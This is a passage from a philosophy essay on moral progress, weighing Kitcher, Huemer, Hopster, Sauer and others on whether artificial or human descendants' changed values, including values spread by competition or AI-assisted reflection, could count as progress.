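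Kitcher's standard is harder to apply to agents designed never to conflict. They might avoid conflict by responding so fully to one another that they settle every difference to everyone's satisfaction, which Kitcher would welcome. They might all want the same thing, leaving no differences to settle. Or their makers might have left out any wish that could get in someone else's way.

The last of these resembles the society that trained its members not to mind robbery. Kitcher can say that those members still have a problem only because he assumes a human nature that does not depend on the training. If designers choose all of an agent's wishes, we cannot ask what it would have wanted without the designers. We could compare it with humans, but that would assume that human wishes are the right standard for it. We could also compare it with other artificial agents, but their designers chose their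 wishes too.

### What might become of the function

One answer is that ethics loses its function when the problem it addresses disappears. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that the long-term moral progress Kitcher relies on is likely. Kitcher reports that they also ask what happens to moral truths if the environment changes dramatically. We might have to say that these truths stop being true, or that they were never true because in some possible environments nobody needs them.

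Kitcher replies that if our descendants became entirely self-sufficient, the ethical project would be over. If they then gave up the rule against lying, the change would be drift by his standard, neither moral progress nor regress, and it would not show that the rule had been wrong for us.

But few descendants would be that self-sufficient. Those in Case C need energy, materials and one another's help, and an agent that relies on saved copies needs somewhere safe to keep them. Even agents that never conflict among themselves may conflict with human beings, who will still need food, land and honest information. Ethics might lose its function in such agents' dealings with one another but not in their dealings with us.

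Another answer is that the function carries over in a more general form. Hunger and childhood helped to cause the original problem, but we can describe it without them, as the problem of agents who depend on one another, want different things and respond only partly to one another's wishes. An artificial society could have this problem and get better at solving it. The functions that Wong and Velleman propose are also general enough to apply to such a society. Artificial agents with no inner conflicts would need a morality of Wong's kind only to help them cooperate. The mutual understanding that Velleman emphasises would be easy for copies of one agent but difficult for agents with very different designs.

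The more general the function, the less it tells us about which rules are better. Buchanan makes this complaint even about the human case, since countless sets of rules take some account of everyone's wishes, from those that give all wishes equal weight to those that are extremely unequal. If the general problem arises only among agents who depend on one another, it also leaves out the neighbours in Case C. To include them, we would have to describe the problem as indifference to anyone whom one's actions affect, and the descendants could fairly ask why they should have to solve that problem.

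A third answer is that new functions replace the old one. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, argues that Kitcher overlooks something about the function of ethics as a technology. According to Kitcher, Adams asks whether it would be "a great joy and happiness" if people prevented all altruism failures, adapting a question that John Stuart Mill asked himself about achieving all his own aims in life. Mill was dismayed to find that his answer was no. Kitcher thinks that a world without altruism failures would be splendid, but that ethics would still be incomplete because new functions keep emerging. The first people to agree on rules about sharing food could not have imagined that ethics would one day help people develop their talents, and we may be no better at imagining what it will do for our descendants.

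This makes Kitcher's standard more flexible but harder to apply. When a new function arises from the way people performed an earlier one, we can at least trace the connection, as Kitcher does from sharing food to protecting strangers. If a society of machines came to value only the number of computations it performed, and this value had nothing to do with living together, it would be odd to call performing computations a new function of ethics. But we could probably trace some path from almost any present value to almost any future one, so a connection does not show that a change is an improvement.

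Kitcher limits this flexibility by insisting that the original function is still the most important one. But his argument from coherence appeals to what we care about, and descendants who care about other things might find that a different view fits their concerns better. Buchanan and Powell avoid this problem by refusing to tie progress to any function, but they then have to rely on particular judgements about what is better, which such descendants may not share.

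For the descendants in Case C, the general form of the function seems the most plausible of the three. They still depend on one another, so they still face the old problem, and nothing in the case suggests that a new function has replaced the old one. We can call their honesty progress even though they are not human. But we cannot use any version of the function that rests on mutual dependence to condemn what they do to their neighbours.

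### Progress in different directions

Artificial descendants could develop in different ways. Suppose two groups settle far apart and lose contact. The members of one group let one another read their memories, so they notice at once when they have ignored somebody's wishes. The other group keeps thoughts private and relies on detailed contracts and quick, fair courts. Over ten thousand years, both groups get steadily better at responding to their members' wishes, but by the end the members of each would find life in the other unbearable.

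Sodoma argues that, on functionalist accounts, two groups with different norms can both have made progress. This holds even if morality has only one function, because different sets of norms can perform it equally well. Velleman likewise thinks that distant communities "may never, not even ideally, converge". Sodoma's argument does not depend on whether human societies have in fact grown more alike.

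Sodoma uses Kant as an example of the opposite view, that all progress leads to the same place. Kant wrote that Europe would probably one day give laws to the other continents. Following Thomas McCarthy, Sodoma reads him as thinking that other societies would progress largely by becoming more like European ones. She does not claim that he meant to justify colonial rule, but she thinks ideas like his made it easier to present some of it as necessary. Similarly, if the group that shares its memories thought that all progress led to openness, it might try to liberate the other group from its privacy. We would make the same assumption if we said that our descendants could improve only by becoming more like us.

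A rule can still fail even if everyone accepts it, because it may do nothing for the function or even obstruct it. Sodoma also admits that functionalists may not be the only people who can allow for different ways of improving. In a note, she cites Sarah McGrath's argument that moral realists need not expect even fully informed and rational people to agree about the moral truth. A realist could add that there may be no moral truth about whether it is better to share memories or keep them private.

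Sodoma writes about human communities, whose moralities arguably have the same function. Her argument less clearly applies to descendants whose moralities have come to serve different functions. We could say that each group's morality had become better at serving its own function, but we might have no way to rank one against the other, just as we do not rank boats against ploughs, though both have improved over the centuries. A change that was progress by one group's standard might be drift, or even regress, by the other's.

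The groups can also follow entirely separate standards only while they remain apart. Countries can drive on different sides of the road without trouble until a road crosses the border. If the two groups met, one might regard reading a stranger's memories as ordinary politeness and the other as assault. They could keep different ways of life, but they would need some common rules, and each would have to respond to wishes it found strange. If they were about equally strong, both would have a reason to try. If one was much stronger, it could do what the descendants in Case C do, and its members would not have learned to act otherwise from thousands of years of progress among themselves.

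## What explains the moral changes of the past

Powerful societies have sometimes abandoned practices they had the power to continue. Britain ended slavery in its colonies in the nineteenth century and gave up most of its empire in the twentieth. If we knew what causes such changes, we could ask whether the same causes would act on our descendants. If people turned against slavery because they reasoned their way to a moral truth, any descendants who can reason might go on improving. But if they did so mainly because hired workers had become a good substitute for slaves, our descendants might never give up wrongs for which they have no convenient substitute.

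### Huemer: liberal values spread because they are true

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues for the more hopeful explanation. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of each and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal in this sense, but Huemer thinks most past societies were very illiberal. He cites these trends, among others:

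- **War.** In societies without modern states, estimates suggest that other people caused between 10 and 30 per cent of all deaths, mostly by killing men in war. The share is far lower today.
- **Murder.** Europe had about 35 murders a year for every 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 now.
- **Torture.** Courts once tortured suspects to make them confess. Over the past four centuries, governments throughout Europe and in most of the world have abolished the practice.
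- **Slavery.** Many societies accepted it for most of recorded history. It is now illegal in every country.
- **Democracy.** No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800. About half were by 2011.

Some of these figures are rough. The estimates for war come from sixteen archaeological sites and seven societies that anthropologists studied, a small sample for most of the human past. Huemer's murder rates imply a much smaller fall than the one Buchanan and Powell report. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, adds that slavery, racism and sexism remain widespread despite the laws against them, and that the trend looks clearer from a Western point of view. He still thinks there is something to explain, because different societies moved in similar directions on several questions at once.

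Huemer's opponents offer debunking explanations, which account for a belief without assuming it is true. He thinks evolution cannot explain liberal values in this way. If these values had always helped people reproduce, they would have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution does not explain them. If they began to help only recently, liberals must have been having more children than everyone else, and there is no reason to believe they have. American attitudes to racial segregation also changed within a few decades, much too fast for genetic change to explain.

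Buchanan and Powell's theory avoids these problems because it does not need genes to change when moralities do. Huemer objects to theories of this kind because aristocrats were among the most secure people in past societies, yet they were the oppressors. This counts against a theory about wealth, but Buchanan and Powell's theory is about perceived threats, and aristocrats had many people to fear.

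Culture can change much faster than genes, but Huemer says we would still need to know why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves to win a war, and slavery may suit farms better than factories, but neither explains why women got the vote or why torture came to seem barbaric. Huemer finds it hard to believe that many separate causes happened to push people towards one coherent outlook.

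His own explanation compares ethics with mathematics and science. He assumes that people can discover some moral truths by thinking, but that emotion and upbringing distort most people's judgement. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors, usually those that can be corrected with a small change to accepted opinion. These reformers tend to win arguments because they are more rational than their opponents. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or politicians, so their views spread, and the next reformers can start from there. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people accepted that other religions should be tolerated, it was easier for others to see that atheists should be too.

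Huemer claims that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and that people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. Since slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would eventually abolish it. In that sense its injustice explains its abolition, though Huemer does not claim that the injustice physically caused anything.

Huemer gives little evidence that reformers were less biased than other people, apart from the fact that we now agree with them. He quotes Aristotle, who saw nothing wrong with hunting people to enslave them, so intelligence and reflection clearly don't guarantee freedom from bias. Hopster says that groups demanding their due changed moral opinion more often than individuals solving moral puzzles did. Sauer asks why liberal values won only recently, when people have been able to reason for a very long time and influential people have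 long argued against bias. Huemer can reply that each generation of reformers can move moral opinion only a little. But we would then expect a long, gradual approach to abolition, and the history of slavery before about 1750 does not look much like one.

### Explanations without moral facts

Hopster, who defends anti-realism, answers Huemer's point about coincidence by denying that the trends were independent. American campaigners for racial and for sexual equality both appealed to rights, and oppressed groups learned arguments and tactics from one another. Countries influenced one another too. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations in 1948. People also tend to absorb the norms of those around them, so widespread values tend to keep spreading.

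This explains why many values changed together, but not why they became more liberal. Hopster attributes that partly to conditions that many societies came to share as they grew richer, healthier and better educated. He cites Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people knew the moral objections to slavery long before abolitionists had much success, and that the campaign succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Industry and global trade also brought people of different ethnicities into regular contact, and norms of equal respect may have helped them cooperate. Finally, people learned from experience, and Hopster thinks that Europe's memory of Nazi rule did much to spread liberal values after 1945.

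He also gives a role to a kind of reasoning that does not require anyone to perceive moral facts, which Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call consistency reasoning. Someone points out that we treat two similar cases differently, and we must either find a relevant difference or change our minds about one of them. Campaigners for women's suffrage could ask what difference between men and women entitled only men to vote. Hopster admits that the demand for consistency can also make people less inclusive. A man who notices that he is kinder to his neighbours than to strangers could become consistent by treating his neighbours worse.

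Hopster counts it as an advantage that he can explain reversals as well as improvements. Huemer can say that bias clouded the Nazis' judgement, but that tells a historian little about why it happened in Germany in the 1930s. The disadvantage is that an explanation that allows for change in any direction gives us little idea of what will happen next. Hopster's one prediction is that a society's moral views will typically change when it lets many more kinds of people into moral discussion.

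Nathan Cofnas explains the spread of liberalism by two processes that have nothing to do with finding the truth. Self-interest drew many people to liberal values, and prosperous societies became better at suppressing violence and made it easier for people to empathise with one another. Cofnas thinks we should not treat empathy as a guide to moral truth, because evolution can explain the moral beliefs empathy gives us. He concludes that convergence on liberal values does not, by itself, support either moral realism or anti-realism.

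Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for one influential form of realism, but thinks there is a hole in Cofnas's own explanation. A realist could question the assumption that self-interest never leads people to moral truth. If morality consists of the terms on which it would be rational for self-interested people to cooperate, as followers of Hobbes believe, then people who become liberals out of self-interest may be discovering what morality requires. But this defence has a serious drawback, because it would also seem to justify the descendants in Case C.

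The anthropologist Joseph Henrich starts his explanation much earlier. As Sauer presents it, the medieval Church's rules about marriage and the family broke up Europe's close-knit kin groups. Without strong clans, people had to deal more with strangers and with associations they chose to join. Over many generations they became more analytical, more self-controlled and more considerate towards people they did not know. Sauer thinks these habits of mind explain the rise of liberal values, and he points out that Henrich's explanation does not need objective moral facts.

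Weak kinship ties alone cannot have ended the Atlantic slave trade, since Europeans ran it long after their clans had dissolved. We still need something like Hopster's economic causes to explain why they stopped. If Henrich is even partly right, though, modern liberal values owe much to the Church's marriage policy, which presumably was not meant to produce them. Under a different policy, Europe might have come to value different things.

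### Does the contingency of progress count against realism?

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, uses this sort of accident in an argument against non-naturalist realism. Non-naturalists like Huemer believe in moral facts that are independent of us and have no effects, and that we know by a kind of rational intuition. Leffler adapts an argument that Sharon Street made about evolution. He calls an influence on our moral attitudes contingent if it does not reliably lead us to such facts, and gives loyalty to one's own group and prejudice as examples. The argument runs as follows:

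1. Contingent influences have shaped our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either there is a relation between these influences and the non-naturalist's moral facts, or there is not.
3. If there is no relation, the influences have almost certainly led us away from the facts.
4. If there is a relation, the influences tend to give us knowledge of the facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to include such a relation.
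5. So we do not know the non-naturalist's moral facts.
6. If we do not know them, non-naturalism is false.
7. So non-naturalism is false.

Leffler supports the first premise by pointing out that we learn most of our moral views from other people, who can pass on falsehoods as easily as truths, and that when we reason, we often start from values we already have. For the fourth premise, he compares Huemer's explanation with the kind social scientists give. For example, trade between countries might make their people think better of one another and so make war less likely. We could test this by checking whether peace follows trade, but it is hard to see how we could test whether a reformer had intuited a moral truth or was only convinced that he had. Huemer's explanation also requires a special kind of fact, and a way of knowing it, that social scientists otherwise do without.

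Huemer anticipates part of this. Most of us believe the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because our culture taught us so, but we still know it, because scientists worked it out by a reliable method. He thinks our culture's rejection of slavery also came from a reliable process. Leffler cannot rule this out by definition, since they disagree about whether the influences on us were reliable. Leffler's argument therefore depends on Huemer's explanation being worse than its rivals, and it does seem worse. Scientists can check the age of the Earth by several independent methods, but we have no comparable check on the reformers, because we judge them by values we learned from them.

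Some realists answer Street by saying that natural selection favours survival and that survival really is good, so evolution could have given us roughly correct values without aiming at them. Leffler replies that this does not help much with values shaped by culture, because human beings share one evolutionary history but almost any moral view could become fashionable.

Even if he is right, many metaethical views remain possible. Leffler assumes that there has been moral progress, and thinks constructivists, quasi-realists and realists who believe that moral facts have effects may be able to explain it. He thinks extreme relativists cannot, because they recognise no shared truths for societies to converge on. Prinz would disagree, since he measures progress by non-moral standards.

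### Was there ever much disagreement?

Huemer and Hopster both assume that different societies' moral values have grown more alike. Sauer thinks people's basic values were never very different. A socialist and a capitalist may detest each other's politics, yet both want the poor to live better and disagree only about which system achieves this. After setting aside such factual disagreements, Sauer finds almost no moral disagreement left. If Sauer is right, Huemer and Hopster have no convergence on basic values to explain.

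His strongest evidence is a study by Oliver Curry and his colleagues, published in 2019. They used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' reports, and selected 60 societies from every inhabited continent to represent humanity as a whole. They looked for passages about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

- helping relatives
- working together for mutual benefit
- returning favours
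- being brave
- deferring to others
- dividing things fairly
- respecting property

They then recorded whether the passages treated this behaviour as good or bad. Sauer reports that it was treated as good in 99.9 per cent of cases.

This agreement is impressive, but a slaveholder could have shared it. He might help his relatives, return his friends' favours, admire courage, expect deference and insist on respect for property, in which he included the people he enslaved. The study is therefore good evidence that people everywhere value cooperation, but it doesn't show whom they think they should cooperate with, and much of the dispute about slavery was over that question.

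Sauer also cites a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which 25,863 adults from 44 countries rated values such as security, tradition, pleasure, achievement and the welfare of all people on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Sauer says that all cultures endorsed every value, though they emphasised them differently. Schwartz published these results in 1994, so they cannot show that people in 1700 already cared about the welfare of everyone. Differences in emphasis can also matter a great deal in practice. If two countries value both security and the welfare of foreigners, the one that puts more weight on security may turn away refugees whom the other admits.

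Jackson and Medvedev compared waves of the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, and reported in 2024 that these differences between countries had grown. They grew most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from much of the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, tended to become more alike. This is a problem for Huemer's claim that societies across the world are converging on liberal values, though he could reply that forty years is a short time and that the rich countries are merely ahead. Hopster can explain the regional pattern more easily, since he expects societies to absorb values from the societies they have most contact with.

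Sauer replies that these differences of emphasis are mild compared with what is conceivable. He cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The Maragoli, a people of western Kenya, consider an offer of about 25 per cent fair, while Americans put the figure at about 45 per cent. Nobody has found a society that thinks cooperation is wrong or that the best way to spend one's life is counting blades of grass. People have disagreed more about the origin of the universe, which they have attributed to a giant turtle, to a god who created it in six days, and to the Big Bang.

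Sauer argues that this agreement counts against realism. In physics, where there are facts to discover, a few experts come to believe things that most people have never heard of or find hard to accept. Moral philosophers have found hardly anything that ordinary people did not already believe in some form. He concludes that realists should expect much more disagreement about basic values than there is. He thinks evolution explains the agreement better, since our ancestors were more likely to leave descendants if they cared for their children and punished cheats.

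But facts do not have to be surprising. Almost everyone agrees that there are trees, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that trees exist. Sauer answers that most realists think moral facts are different, and that we need investigation or careful thought to find them. This is a good answer to Huemer, who thinks moral reformers see truths that their neighbours miss. It is less effective against a realist who thinks that the most basic moral truths are obvious and that people have mainly found excuses for ignoring them.

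Even if Sauer is right about basic values, we still need to explain why people started applying them to slaves, women and foreigners when they did. Sauer himself takes much of that explanation from Henrich.

### Which of these causes would act on our descendants?

Ordinary causes can explain most of the changes that Huemer attributes to moral insight, but we cannot tell how much each cause contributed. Hopster may be right that the changes in different countries were parts of one connected process. If so, we have far fewer independent examples than countries. We also cannot test whether abolition would still have happened in the nineteenth century without wage labour.

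Sauer nevertheless thinks that social change is biased towards moral improvement, though nothing guarantees it. As societies grow, more people gain the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms, and institutions preserve what earlier generations have learned. His view is reasonable as long as these conditions last. But if prosperity and safety made people more empathetic, as Cofnas thinks, a long period of poverty and violence could make them less so. If abolition depended on the availability of hired labour, we do not know how well our opposition to slavery would survive in an economy where forced labour was much more profitable.

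It is also unclear which of our values these causes would preserve. Huemer would see the descendants in Case B, who no longer value individual choice for its own sake, as an exception to a very long trend. On Henrich's account, many of us value choice highly partly because of an unusual history of weak families and voluntary associations. Descendants with a different history could lose that value without becoming less rational.

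Most of the causes would have little effect on the descendants in Case C, who are already prosperous and safe and do not need their neighbours. If they are artificial, they may not be capable of empathy as we know it. Consistency reasoning does not require a human body or childhood, but it can only extend an existing concern, and these descendants already apply their rule about power consistently.

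Of these mechanisms, Huemer's would carry over most easily to artificial descendants. If any rational mind can see moral truths, descendants without our evolved biases might see them sooner than we do. But all his evidence concerns humans, and much of it has other explanations. The people who listened to abolitionists had felt pain, had parents and usually loved somebody, and there is no historical example of a moral reformer persuading anyone without such experiences.

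## Can a change produced by competition count as progress?

Whatever ended slavery in the British colonies, many people had to stop accepting it. In Case D, the communities that put growth first crowd out the rest without anyone changing their mind. Whether this is progress depends partly on what is good or bad about their values, and it may also depend on how those values came to prevail.

### Chance, selection and reflection

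Values can become more or less common by chance. For example, some villages in a region might let daughters inherit land. If a flood happens to destroy most of those villages, the custom becomes rare, even though it had nothing to do with the flood.

Selection occurs when a value spreads or dies out because of its own effects. If villages where daughters inherit keep more of their young women, they will have more children and found more new villages, and the custom will spread with them, even if nobody notices. People can also change their values by reflecting on the reasons for and against them. Parents might conclude, for example, that they have no good reason to leave everything to their sons.

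Most real changes come from a mixture of competition and people's reasons. Sauer describes each generation as copying the previous generation's moral code, with some random and some systematic differences. A villager who adopts the custom of his prosperous neighbours has a reason, but he may be wrong about why they prosper.

Selection can transform a society without changing a single mind. Suppose that the holders of one set of values make up 1 per cent of a population and grow by 10 per cent in each period, while everyone else grows by 5 per cent. All children keep their parents' values. After *n* periods, the ratio of the first group to the rest is

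(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^*n*

This reaches 1 when *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05), or about 98.8, so the first group becomes the majority after about 99 periods. It makes up 9 per cent of the population after 50 periods and 99 per cent after 198.

If the population began with 10,000 people, then over those 99 periods the first group has grown from 100 to about 1.25 million, and the rest from 9,900 to about 1.24 million. The rest have lost their majority even though they grew about 125-fold. If the first group grew by 6 per cent instead of 10, it would still pass half, but only after about 485 periods.

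A few people changing their values can cancel the effect of faster growth. If one in twenty members of the faster-growing group adopted the other group's values in each period, the group would grow by about 4.5 per cent instead of 10, and it would never catch up. Selection therefore works best on values that people rarely reconsider.

### Does it matter how the values prevailed?

One view is that a change for the better is progress whatever produced it. Kitcher wants a better method for making progress, but he says that past progress was "typically made blindly". The people who first agreed on rules could not have described their problem as he does, but their rules were progress if they reduced altruism failures.

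Sauer attributes much of moral progress to cultural evolution, in which people pass on customs and skills with small changes and some versions spread more than others. He compares moral rules to the way the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The process fails if they skip a step, but cyanide poisoning builds up over years, so they cannot easily see what the steps are for. Sauer thinks that moral institutions also contain solutions that nobody designed or fully understands. He concludes that a society's moral progress often depends on its members' conformity, deference and gullibility.

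We know the old method of preparing the root works because we can measure the cyanide left after baking. We have no such test for an inherited moral rule unless we already have a standard for judging it. A rule's survival is not enough to show that it is good. Kitcher cites a theorem by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishment allows cooperation to evolve in sizeable groups, but also allows anything else to evolve. A cruel custom can last as long as a kind one if people punish whoever breaks it.

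Sauer answers that cultural evolution has a bias towards the good, because human interests partly determine which customs spread. People can see that another society treats its members better, and can copy it or move there. In an example he takes from Henrich, the German town of Magdeburg began to develop a set of laws and civic institutions in the tenth century, and more than 80 other cities copied them over the following centuries. Under the new laws, a man no longer had to answer for a murder his son had committed. This made punishment both fairer and more effective, and Sauer thinks moral and practical advantages often go together.

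The example supports him only where people can compare and choose. People do neither in Case D, where nobody copies the growing communities or moves to them because life there is better. Their values spread because they have more children and take up more room.

Constructivists have more reason to care about how a society came to hold its values. On the strictest procedural view, a change counts as progress only if people followed the right procedure. Nobody followed it in Case D, so on this view the competition there could not produce progress, however good the result. Other constructivists can say that a moral view is correct if people who reasoned properly would accept it. A society might then arrive at a correct view by accident, just as a pupil can guess the answer to a sum.

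Buchanan and Powell trust a judgement of progress more when people formed it with good information, open discussion and some protection against bias. Selection requires none of these conditions and can even work against them, since a community may grow faster if its members never hear about other ways to live. An accidental improvement could still count as progress in their wide sense, but usually not in their robust sense.

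For an expressivist, whether it matters how a change came about is a moral question, so she can take either side. Marta, who cares about whatever can suffer, may welcome any change that reduces suffering. Owen may disapprove of values that spread for reasons unrelated to their merits, and refuse to call such a change progress until someone has examined it.

### Progress by luck

Albersmeier asks whether moral progress can happen by a fluke. She imagines a virus that makes a whole society unable to digest milk, just as plant milk becomes much easier to buy. The dairy industry collapses and cows no longer suffer in it, but nobody ever realises that it was cruel. She agrees that this change is morally desirable but denies that it is moral progress, because the people did not act as moral agents. If the same thoughtless choices had turned out badly, we would have blamed the people for not thinking.

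Albersmeier does not require much thought for a change to count as moral progress. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gave up hunting as a teenager after he watched a man stroll after a wounded bird that was trying to escape across the ground, and she sees no reason to deny that this was progress merely because the insight took no effort. She also sees no need to exclude Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's example of Geert, a racist who sincerely renounces his views after someone secretly tampers with his brain. She requires that people's moral views improve along with their behaviour, but what caused the improvement matters much less to her.

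Sauer would count the end of the dairy industry as progress in his wide sense, and he thinks better attitudes usually follow such changes. As fewer infants die, for instance, people become less willing to tolerate the deaths that remain. The grandchildren of Albersmeier's milk drinkers might similarly be appalled by how people used to treat cows. Albersmeier could agree that moral progress had occurred by then.

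Sauer also argues that if unintended benefits are not moral progress, then unintended harms are not moral regress. Climate change would not count as regress, for example, because it is mostly a side effect of innocent activities like driving to work. This is less awkward for his opponents than he suggests, because people who go on causing a harm after they have learned about it can hardly call it a mere accident, and their failure to act is a moral failure.

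In a lucky version of Case D, communities that deal fairly with strangers attract more trading partners and so grow faster, and after many generations almost everyone believes in dealing fairly with strangers. Nobody foresaw this or changed their mind. But unlike in the dairy case, the people at the end have better moral views as well as better behaviour. They keep their promises to foreigners because they think they should, not because it helps their communities grow.

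It seems right to call this progress. An orchestra can improve because better players replace its weaker ones as they retire, even if no individual ever plays better than before. The society in the lucky case has improved in the same way, though nobody in it deserves credit. But if the causes that favoured fairness were temporary, we should not expect the improvement to continue. Sauer accepts that progress must be systematic, not just lucky, before anyone can say that history tends towards it.

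How a change in values came about matters more when we cannot judge the result directly. If competition happens to make people fairer, we can call that progress because we already believe in fairness. If our descendants hold values that we don't understand, we have no such check, and the way they came to hold them may be the best evidence we have. A long and open discussion would be some reason to think that they had noticed something we had missed, but a high birth rate among people with those values would not.

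### Case D: who could call it progress?

The people at the end of Case D could call the change progress, because their world contains more of what they value. This tells us little, since they learned the standard from the winners. Still, it would be unfair to dismiss their values just because selection made them common. Selection explains why so many people value growth, but each of them values it because somebody taught them to, which is how most of us got our values too. However, they cannot cite the general agreement as evidence that growth is worth pursuing, because there would have been just as much agreement if it were not.

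Kitcher does not object to blind change, so he would judge this change by how it affected the problems that ethics exists to solve. The growing communities may produce plenty of food and protect their members well. But they care more about output than contentment, so they probably neglect many of their members' wishes, and they crowd out neighbours who wanted to stay where they were. The range of lives open to people has also shrunk. Kitcher never treats growth as good in itself. In his history, early rules helped societies grow, and as they grew, some of their rules and stories divided people and narrowed their sympathies. He would probably call Case D regress on the whole, with some progress in how people meet their basic needs.

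Buchanan and Powell could also approve of the food and object to the crowding. They would see a further loss, because by the end hardly anyone knows from experience what it is like to live in a community devoted to art or leisure, so people are worse placed to judge their own values than their ancestors were. Competition for land also produces the signs of danger that, on their theory, lead people to exclude outsiders.

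An expressivist could hold moral views that are quite favourable to Case D. Total utilitarianism, for example, holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so extra people make the world better if their lives are good enough. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with family size. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian could regard the smaller actual population as an enormous loss. She might therefore welcome communities that put growth first. But because they prefer growth to contentment, she would need to know whether their members' lives were worth living and how much worse off the displaced people were.

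Among constructivists, Kitcher in his later work would consider the objections of everyone a decision might affect, and the people displaced by growth would have objected. Street would presumably say that each community always had reasons to pursue what it valued. On that view, lovers of art had reason to protect their way of life but failed to, and nobody's reasons became better or worse. That comes close to calling the change drift, although someone who valued art could still call it a loss.

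Wilson would deny that the change was progress, because nobody learned anything. Prinz would ask whether the new morality was stable and whether it made people better off. A morality that values growth above everything does not look stable. A population that grows by 10 per cent a period becomes more than 12,000 times as large after 99 periods, and the land will run out. The society would then have to frustrate its own members or revise its morality.

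Realists can say that Case D was progress if growth is what matters most, whether or not anyone reflected on it. But this would be a remarkable coincidence unless something connects what spreads with what is good. Forethought makes this point about futures in general. Nobody aimed at flight, but it evolved several times because wings helped animals to reproduce. So a process can reach a small target that nobody aims at, provided that hitting the target furthers the process. Valuing growth helps communities to grow, but we need a separate explanation of why it would also make their lives better.

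### What the competition would have to reward

That explanation would need to show why competition favoured a value that we have independent reason to approve of. In the lucky version of Case D, it did so because success depended on dealing fairly with strangers. Nothing guarantees this, since what spreads may be only a rough proxy for what is good. Fair dealing also helps a community succeed only when its partners have something to offer, so competition of this kind could still produce the morality of Case C. Competition would protect the weak only if ignoring them put a community at a disadvantage, as might happen if traders refused to do business with any community that took its neighbours' land.

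Whether competition produces progress also depends on how the winners spread. Magdeburg's laws spread because other towns adopted them, and the people of those towns lived to benefit from them. Early states often spread by force. In Sauer's account, hunter-gatherers who survived infancy had fairly long lives, considerable leisure and a lot of control over what they did. The first states took much of that away. They made people work long hours, taxed their grain, and often killed those who refused to join. States prevailed anyway because they were larger and better at war, and Sauer thinks that some societies have only recently regained the wellbeing people had before farming.

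Early states are the best historical evidence against trusting competition to produce progress. They made most people worse off for thousands of years and still outcompeted other societies. Sauer wonders whether human society could have developed much without a period of such states. Even if it could not, the later benefits do not show that early states were an improvement for the people who lived in them.

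People must also be able to leave. If members of the growing communities could easily visit their neighbours and join them, the growing communities would keep only those who preferred life there, and a steady loss of one member in twenty could be enough to stop their spread. The alternatives have to survive long enough for people to see them, because once competition has eliminated every rival, people can no longer find out whether the winner was better. If a competition rewards fair treatment, spreads its results mainly by attracting people and leaves some alternatives standing, most of the accounts could call its result progress. But that result would then come in good part from people reflecting on the alternatives and choosing between them.

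### Reflection and competition after advanced AI

Advanced AI might let people reflect far more than they can now. Forethought suggests that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought from a different starting point. AI advisers could also correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. If most moral disagreement comes from such mistakes, people might come to agree, and reflection would matter more than selection.

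The essay doubts that more reflection would make people's values converge. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so they may agree only because they have not yet had the chance to diverge. They also agree on things like health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for, and may then disagree much more.

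People may also not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after many years of ethical thought you would conclude that the money should go to a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and according to the essay, many people are likely to use AI advisers in the same way, to get more of what they already want.

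These doubts apply whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, Forethought thinks they would probably strike most people as strange, and that people might not act on them even after learning them. If there are none, people who begin with different values and revise them by different methods have little reason to end up with the same ones. This is a problem for an anti-realist who hopes that reflection will lead her descendants to values she would endorse. But an anti-realist who is content with progress in different directions does not need such agreement.

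Forethought also describes selection working through saving. Some people prefer to spend now, while others save and invest for the long run. Over time the savers will own more and more, by the same arithmetic as for population, without having persuaded or coerced anyone. People who want to help others in the distant future have a reason to save, so their values might win, but so might the values of any other patient person, including someone who wants to own galaxies as collector's items.

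The essay calls anything that could prevent a good outcome a "blocker." One is extinction. Another is that humanity might never choose its future, so that evolutionary forces explain what happens better than anyone's decisions do. This could happen even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. For example, every community might prefer to slow down but fear that the others would overtake it. Some ideas might also be so contagious that people adopt them on first hearing and cannot give them up, and early decisions might bind everyone who comes later.

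All of this is argument about the future, and the essay reports no observed case of AI changing a society's values. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote it, once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, below 1 per cent of what it might be. He later moved closer to 10 per cent and then settled between 5 and 10. He revised these personal judgements in response to arguments, not new data.

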